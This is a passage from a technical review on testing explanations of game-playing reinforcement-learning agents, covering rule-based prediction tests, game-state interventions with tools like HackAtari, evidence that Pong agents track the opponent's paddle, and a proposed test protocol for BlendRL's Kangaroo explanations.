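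This review also shows why people are imperfect judges of such predictions. The models had to assess whether a proposed next action was right. Compared with the agent's actual moves, 67 per cent of GPT-3.5's assessments were correct, but a human reviewer accepted only 60 per cent. The researchers explain that the agent sometimes acted illogically and the reviewer counted those actions as wrong. A test of explanations should score predictions against the agent's actual moves, including the illogical ones.

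Lu and colleagues conclude that complex states and the models' existing beliefs about the best behaviour limit how well the models understand agents. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with current models, which probably make far fewer arithmetic mistakes. It is less clear whether their predictions are still biased towards sensible play. Suntharamoorthy and colleagues used newer models, including GPT-5, but asked them to explain failures, not predict actions.

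### Turning explanations into rules

A program can also use an explanation to predict the agent's actions, in place of a reader. *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, by Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (January 2026), converts explanations into rules and compares the actions those rules produce with the agent's recorded actions.

The method starts with about 10,000 steps of recorded play. It replaces each number in a state with a level such as "low" or "high", groups the states in which the agent took a given action, and keeps the conditions that occur often. A template turns these into text. For an agent that tilts mobile-phone antennas, the answer to "When will you uptilt?" includes "interference is below medium and throughput is low".

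Each condition then becomes a rule with a weight. In the best version, the weight is the share of matching states in which the agent took the rule's action. If 100 recorded states match "the pole leans right" and the agent pushed right in 80 of them, the rule for pushing right has a weight of 0.8. The program adds up the weights for each action and picks the action with the highest total. If no condition matches, it uses the closest condition.

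Terra and colleagues measured how often the rules chose the agent's recorded action. They also report F1, which takes into account both false predictions of an action and missed ones. The settings differ between the tasks, so the table shows the range of results and isn't a fair ranking:

| Task | Levels per input | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car, after refinement | 5 | 93.7% | 88.9% |
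| Antenna tilt, after refinement | 6 | 80.2% | 70.7% |
| CartPole, average over several settings | 2 | 74.0% | 72.7% |
| Lunar Lander, average over several settings | 2 | 49.0% | 35.5% |

They also let the rules control the game. In CartPole, rules that matched almost three quarters of the agent's actions earned only about 15 per cent of the highest reward. A few wrong pushes at critical moments can make the pole fall but barely lower the average agreement. In Mountain Car, the rules completed the task in some episodes.

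In the antenna task, the rules that best matched the agent's choices didn't earn the most reward. They matched 80.2 per cent of the choices and earned an average reward of 0.505 per step, while simpler rules that matched 70.4 per cent earned 0.544 and the agent itself earned 0.554. Agreement is therefore a better test of whether an explanation describes the agent than reward, which measures how good the explanation is as advice.

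These scores are for texts generated from a template, and a language model only converted the user's question into a database query. Terra and colleagues also had DeepSeek-14B, DeepSeek-32B and Mixtral-8x7B put the data into words, but the models left out some of the information and presented some observations badly. The paper gives no error rate for this, and larger models would probably do better. Still, a good score for the underlying rules doesn't apply to a language model's account of them. To test that account, someone would have to convert the text back into rules and test those.

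### From a whole policy to one move

Terra and colleagues' method describes a whole policy, so its score means something different when the method is applied to a single action. Rules that agree with the agent on 94 per cent of 10,000 recorded steps can still be wrong about a particular move. If the rules choose a different action in that state, they can't explain the move.

An explanation of one move also covers only part of the policy. "It went right because ladder1 was on its right on the same floor" suggests a rule for going right, but none for climbing or punching. Testing the explanation only in states that match its condition is fairer than penalising it for failing to predict those other moves.

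In an invented example, the condition holds in 2,000 of 10,000 recorded steps, and the kangaroo goes right in 1,500 of those 2,000, so the rule is correct 75 per cent of the time when it applies. The ladder helps predict the move if the kangaroo goes right in only 40 per cent of the other states, but if it goes right in 75 per cent of those too, the explanation adds nothing to the observation that the agent usually goes right.

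The explanation may still be true despite the 500 exceptions. A monkey may have been nearby in most of them, putting BlendRL's neural network in control. Explanations of single moves rarely list such exceptions, so whoever writes the rule has to decide whether to add "when no monkey is nearby" and whether the explanation is about ladder1 or any ladder. Each decision can change the score, so it is best to write the rule before looking at the results.

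### Predicting from something that accompanies the cause

Even in a carefully designed prediction test, a false explanation can help readers predict the agent's moves. Suppose a Pong agent moves towards the height of the opponent's paddle and ignores the ball. In 950 of 1,000 recorded states, the ball and the opponent's paddle are in the same direction from the agent's own paddle. One explanation attributes the agent's moves to the ball, and another attributes them to the opponent's paddle. Without an explanation, readers predict 60 per cent of the moves correctly.

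| Explanation | All 1,000 states | The 50 states where ball and paddle differ |
|---|---|---|
| "It follows the ball" | 95% | 0% |
| "It follows the opponent's paddle" | 100% | 100% |

The false explanation has a normalised gain of 0.35 / 0.40, or 87.5 per cent, far above anything Mayne and colleagues measured.

In a test with 100 randomly chosen states, the explanations would lead to different predictions in only about five, so they could easily look equally good. Selecting more of these states from the recordings would show the difference. If the ball and the paddle always move together in the recordings, both explanations score 100 per cent, and the only way to distinguish them is to change the game so that the ball and the paddle move in opposite directions.

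## Testing an explanation by changing the game

If the kangaroo went right because of ladder1, it should be less likely to go right once the ladder is somewhere else. To test this, a program can load the state in which the agent chose to go right, move only the ladder, and compare the agent's action probabilities before and after. Researchers call such a deliberate change an *intervention*.

### Comparing the probabilities

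If an edit turns state s into state s′, its effect on the move to the right is

effect = π(right|s) − π(right|s′)

In the earlier BlendRL example, the kangaroo is to the left of ladder1 and the rules give "right" a probability of 0.47. Suppose the program moves the ladder to the kangaroo's other side, so that the truth values of left_of and right_of swap. The rules then give "right" only 0.26. If the neural network's probabilities don't depend on the ladder, the overall probabilities are:

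| Situation | β | Ladder on the right | Ladder on the left | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing nearby | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| Monkey nearby | 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.02 |

The edit supports the ladder explanation when nothing is nearby and counts against it when a monkey is.

Comparing probabilities is better than comparing moves, because the agent draws its moves at random. Even with nothing nearby, reliably detecting the difference between probabilities of 0.40 and 0.23 would take over a hundred draws from each version of the state. Getting the probabilities directly takes only one calculation per version.

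Researchers more often edit a whole game and compare the agent's scores. This is useful for discovering habits, but a score combines the results of thousands of moves, so it doesn't show why the agent made any one of them.

### Why games suit this test

An emulator can save a state, restore it exactly and continue from there as often as needed. The agent can also compute its action probabilities for an edited state without consequences, which is hard to arrange for a robot or a car.

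The source code of the Atari games isn't public, so *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) edits the console's memory while the game runs. In Freeway, for example, ten memory cells hold the colours of the cars, and setting them to 0 turns every car black. In Pong, two cells hold the height of the opponent's paddle, but the game overwrites one of them at every step, so only an edit to the other has any effect. Anyone who uses this method should check on the screen that the object changed. *JAXtari* (2026), a version of the Arcade Learning Environment designed for speed and easy modification, may make such edits easier.

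A researcher can edit either the game or the facts that BlendRL's rules use. Setting the truth value of left_of to 0 tests only the rules, because the neural network doesn't receive that value. Moving the ladder in the game changes both the object list and the pixels, so it tests the whole agent.

### How an edit can mislead

An edit can produce a state unlike any the agent encountered in training. If the edit removes a ladder, the probability of "right" may fall because the screen is unfamiliar, even if the agent wasn't heading for the ladder. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, raise the same objection to heat maps made by blurring or masking parts of the image, because the game could never produce the altered images.

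Some agents receive several frames at once. If the program edits only the latest of four frames, the ladder appears to jump, which never happens in the game. It is safer to move the ladder in all four frames, to a place where ladders sometimes appear, than to delete it from a single frame. Removing an unrelated object of similar size also shows how much the agent reacts to any change at all.

An edit can also change more than the researcher intended, which Atrey and colleagues call "fat-hand". For example, a researcher could make "player is left of ladder1" false by moving the kangaroo instead of the ladder, but this also changes the kangaroo's distance from the monkeys and its position on the screen. An agent that goes right whenever it is in the left half of the screen would then seem to respond to the ladder.

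Sometimes two causes are each sufficient for the move. For example, an agent might go right if there is a ladder on its right or a coconut on its left. When both are present, removing only one doesn't change the move, so testing them one at a time would wrongly suggest that neither is a cause. BlendRL can behave like this when there is a second ladder on the same floor. Because the score for "right" depends almost entirely on the highest-scoring ladder, removing one of two equally good ladders leaves the probability of going right at about 47 per cent. Removing combinations of objects solves this problem, but with n candidate causes there are 2ⁿ combinations, or 16 for four objects.

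### The precedent: claims about heat maps

When people look at an agent's heat map, they often see some relevant objects and supply a reason, as a language model does with a list of facts. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) describes a Pong agent whose heat map highlighted little besides its own paddle as the ball approached. The paper presents this as evidence that the agent had adapted too closely to its opponent.

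Atrey and colleagues found 46 claims of this kind in 11 papers. Forty of them offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with additional experimental evidence. Some were practically untestable, such as the claim that an agent had misunderstood a diver as an enemy.

The researchers then trained agents on two games, Breakout and Amidar, and tested three claims of their own, based on what they saw in the heat maps. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. In Amidar, the player has to cover a network of passages while avoiding enemies. The researchers used Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets researchers set the game state directly.

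| Game | Claim | Edit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | The agent aims at tunnels in the wall | Shift or mirror the bricks, sometimes with the ball and paddle | The highlighting of the tunnel depended on its location |
| Amidar | The agent uses the displayed score to find its way | Reset, randomise, freeze or count down the displayed score | Play got worse to varying degrees, while the highlighting stayed similar |
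| Amidar | The agent detects nearby enemies and so avoids them | Move enemies closer or farther away | The highlighting of enemies hardly changed |

The well-known claim about tunnels did not hold in general. The highlighting should have followed the tunnel to its new position, but it didn't do so consistently. The claim about enemies did not hold either. Even before any editing, 1,000 frames of ordinary play showed little relation between an enemy's distance and its highlighting, so existing recordings would have been enough to cast doubt on the claim.

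In the experiment with the score, the displayed score affected the agent's play, although a person has no reason to look at it when choosing a path. An explainer working from a description of Amidar would probably never mention it. The heat map correctly highlighted the score but didn't show how the agent used it. Changes in the highlighting were only weakly correlated with changes in reward (0.04 to 0.27).

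For tunnels and enemies, however, Atrey and colleagues measured only the heat map's highlighting, not the agent's moves. Their agent may still have aimed at some tunnels without the heat map showing it. The results cast more doubt on inferring explanations from heat maps than on each explanation itself. Comparing the agent's action probabilities before and after changing the game would test the explanations directly.

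### Pong with a different opponent

In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) changed the game of Pong and measured how the agent played. They had trained agents whose policies are decision trees over relations between objects. In one Pong state, the tree's choice depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles and very little on the ball. The researchers then found that the opponent follows the ball with a slight delay. Over 100,000 frames, the correlation between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle was 0.996.

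Researchers made the opponent invisible, although it kept playing. Agents trained on the ordinary game had scored about 16 or 17 points there, but they dropped to about −21, the level of random play, when the opponent was hidden. This happened to both the decision trees and the purely neural agents. The neural agents' heat maps had looked sensible because they highlighted the ball and both paddles.

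An invisible opponent makes the screen look strange, which could have confused a network by itself. A second version of the game avoids this problem with a "lazy" opponent, which stays visible but stands still after returning the ball until the agent hits it back. In *HackAtari*, the scores of neural agents trained with PPO fell from 16.0 points to −12.6 against this opponent.

Two further results make it unlikely that the altered games are too hard. Agents trained against the lazy opponent from the start reached 18.1 points. When the researchers removed the opponent from the decision-tree agents' inputs before training, the resulting agents could play both the ordinary game and the one with the invisible opponent.

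*Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) reports a similar result in a custom version of Pong. Agents trained against an opponent that always tracked the ball, and they often beat it with 21 points. But they did no better than random play against a person or an opponent that tracked the ball only part of the time.

Together, these experiments are strong evidence that many Pong agents depend on the opponent. The falling scores show that something about the opponent matters, and the decision tree shows what one of the agents calculated from it.

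### Does this apply to INSIGHT's agent?

INSIGHT's formulas and gradients suggest that its Pong policy responds much more to the opponent's paddle than to the ball. The altered games make this more believable, because other agents learned the same habit from the same opponent. Using object positions instead of pixels does not prevent the habit, because, as *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025) points out, an object-centric representation still contains the correlation between the ball and the paddle.

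But none of these experiments included INSIGHT's agent, and not every agent has the habit. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested six kinds of neural agent against the lazy opponent. Five fell to between −13 and −18 points. The sixth, IMPALA, which has a more complex network, scored 6 instead of 9, a difference small enough to be chance. INSIGHT's own formulas are therefore still the best evidence about it.

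Playing INSIGHT against the lazy opponent would be a simple, direct test of this reading. If the reading is right, INSIGHT's average of 20.9 points should fall sharply. An invisible opponent would be a worse test, because INSIGHT may represent a missing object by the coordinates (0, 0), which also mean "at the top of the screen". The agent would then respond to an opponent in the wrong place rather than to no opponent.

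Even a sharp fall in performance would confirm only that the agent has a general habit, not why it made a particular move. In the one move that GPT-4 explained, the recorded position of the agent's own paddle mattered far more than that of the opponent's paddle.

### Easier games, lower scores

The 2025 experiments covered 17 games, and most of the changes were meant to make the games easier or leave their difficulty unchanged. The table shows typical scores before and after five of them:

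| Game | Change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Lazy opponent | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Kangaroo | No monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Seaquest | No enemies | 5,916 → 268 | 1,836 → 0 | 951 → 0 |
| Freeway | Cars stand still | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Breakout | Paddle and ball are red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |

To check that the changes didn't make the games harder for people, the researchers had about 130 volunteers practise one game each and then play an altered version. Average scores rose in 13 of 15 games. They fell in Ms. Pacman, which had a new maze, and slightly in Bank Heist, which had extra police cars.

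A drop in score shows that the agent depended on something in the ordinary game, but doesn't show what that was. In Breakout, only the colours changed, so the cause is clear. In Kangaroo, removing the monkeys changes how the screen looks, how dangerous the game is and how many points are available, all at the same time. Punching monkeys earns points, so an agent that had learned only to punch them would lose its source of points.

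The Kangaroo scores still cast doubt on the explanation that these neural agents move right because they need to reach the joey, however sensible it sounds. If they had been climbing towards the joey, removing the monkeys should have made that easier.

Simplifying a game didn't always lower agents' scores. In the shooting game Star Gunner, three of the six kinds of agent, including DQN and IMPALA, scored far higher when the flying enemies stood still. Researchers have to test whether each agent depends on a particular detail in each game, even when earlier agents did.

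### What BlendRL's robustness shows

Shindo and colleagues also tested BlendRL in modified games. They removed the enemies from Kangaroo and Seaquest and the barrels from Donkey Kong. They also used a version of Kangaroo with ladders in different places. The average returns over ten seeds (runs with different random numbers) were:

| Agent | Kangaroo | Seaquest | Donkey Kong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural (PPO) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
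| BlendRL | 187 ± 120 | 113 ± 106 | 263 ± 124 |

The researchers conclude that BlendRL can still complete the tasks because it relies on its rules for navigation. This is plausible, since the rules for finding ladders don't depend on monkeys. But the results vary widely, especially in Seaquest. The researchers also report only one figure for Kangaroo, so it doesn't show the separate effect of moving the ladders.

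The neural agent's zeros are also a weak baseline. In *HackAtari*, PPO agents scored 0 in Kangaroo without enemies and in Donkey Kong without barrels, even when they had trained on those versions. Random play also scored 0. The change may therefore not have caused the neural agent's failure. The agent may never have been able to find the way up, whereas BlendRL started with rules about ladders.

If an agent still plays well after the game is changed, that doesn't show that an explanation of any particular move is true. Removing the monkeys also removes the states in which BlendRL's network usually takes over from its rules, and an explanation based on rules is most likely to be false for moves made in those states. BlendRL could climb perfectly without monkeys and still go right because of a monkey in the ordinary game, in which case "It went right to reach the ladder" would be false for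 that move.

An explanation of an agent's first move can also be correct even if the agent scores low in the modified game. The agent may go right because of a ladder, climb it and then fail for some other reason.

Relocating the ladders comes closer to testing the explanation, because an agent that follows them to their new places must be using their positions somehow. But the test would have to compare action probabilities in the state where the agent made the move, rather than returns over whole games.

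### A protocol for the Kangaroo explanation

The following protocol applies these lessons to the Kangaroo text. It is a proposal, and no published run of it seems to exist. The published prompt doesn't include a saved state, so the test would start by collecting, say, 100 states in which BlendRL goes right and the explainer receives the same two ladder facts. For each state:

1. Record β and the probability of every action for the network, the rules and the whole agent.
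2. Move ladder1 to the kangaroo's left on the same floor. This makes "player is on left of ladder1" false but keeps the other cited fact true.
3. Restore the state and move ladder1 to another floor. Because BlendRL's left_of function also checks the level, this makes both cited facts false. To test "same floor" alone, set its truth value to 0 in the rules' calculation.
4. Restore the state and remove something the text doesn't cite. A piece of fruit serves as a control, and a nearby monkey as a possible rival cause.
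5. Give the explainer the original facts with a different action, such as "left".

Three hypotheses about the move lead to different predictions:

| Measurement | The ladder rule caused the move | The network reacted to a monkey | The network goes right in the left half of the screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| β in the original state | Low | High | High |
| Ladder1 moved to the left | "Right" falls, "left" rises | Little change | Little change |
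| Ladder1 moved to another floor | "Right" falls | Little change | Little change |
| Fruit removed | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Monkey removed, network's probability only | No clear prediction | "Right" falls | Little change |
| Kangaroo and nearby objects moved together to the right half | Little change | Little change | "Right" falls |

The row about the monkey uses the network's own probability because removing a monkey also lowers β, which gives the rules more weight. In the example at the start of this section, the rules also favour "right", so if the network's probability fell from 0.6 to 0.1, the overall probability would fall only from 0.59 to 0.40. The overall probability would therefore understate the monkey's influence, because the ladder acts as a backup cause.

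The tester should decide in advance how large a fall in the action's probability would support the explanation. If removing the fruit changes the probability as much as moving the ladder does, the agent is probably reacting to the edit itself, and the result is weak evidence about the ladder.

Confirming the ladder's role would not confirm the whole explanation, because the explainer also wrote that the agent needed the ladder to reach the joey. The program could test this purpose by moving the joey elsewhere on the screen. None of the printed rules mentions the joey, so the rules should give the same move wherever it is, and any effect would have to come from the network.

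The swapped action in step 5 tests the explainer rather than the agent. If the kangaroo is to the left of the ladder and the swapped action is "left", a good explainer would write that the facts don't account for the move. A worse one might write that the kangaroo was stepping back to deal with monkeys before climbing. If an explainer gave confident reasons for 95 of 100 real moves and 90 of 100 swapped ones, the fact that it gave a confident reason would be almost no evidence that the reason was true.

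This check is easy to run because it needs only the prompt and the language model, but passing it isn't enough. An explainer might reject "left" simply because it is a bad move, and agents sometimes make bad moves. Such an explainer would be a good judge of Kangaroo moves but might still give the wrong reason for a good one. Detecting that error requires editing the game.

Similar edits can also be used to train language models to explain their own answers. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for mentioning an inserted word or phrase only if it had changed their answer. This raised the correlation between an insertion's influence on the answer and its mention in the explanation from near zero to as much as 0.664. The skill carried over to new sets of questions, but only weakly, if at all, to a different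 type of insertion. Training a model to explain a game-playing agent would require rewards based on changes in the agent's actions instead of the model's own answers.
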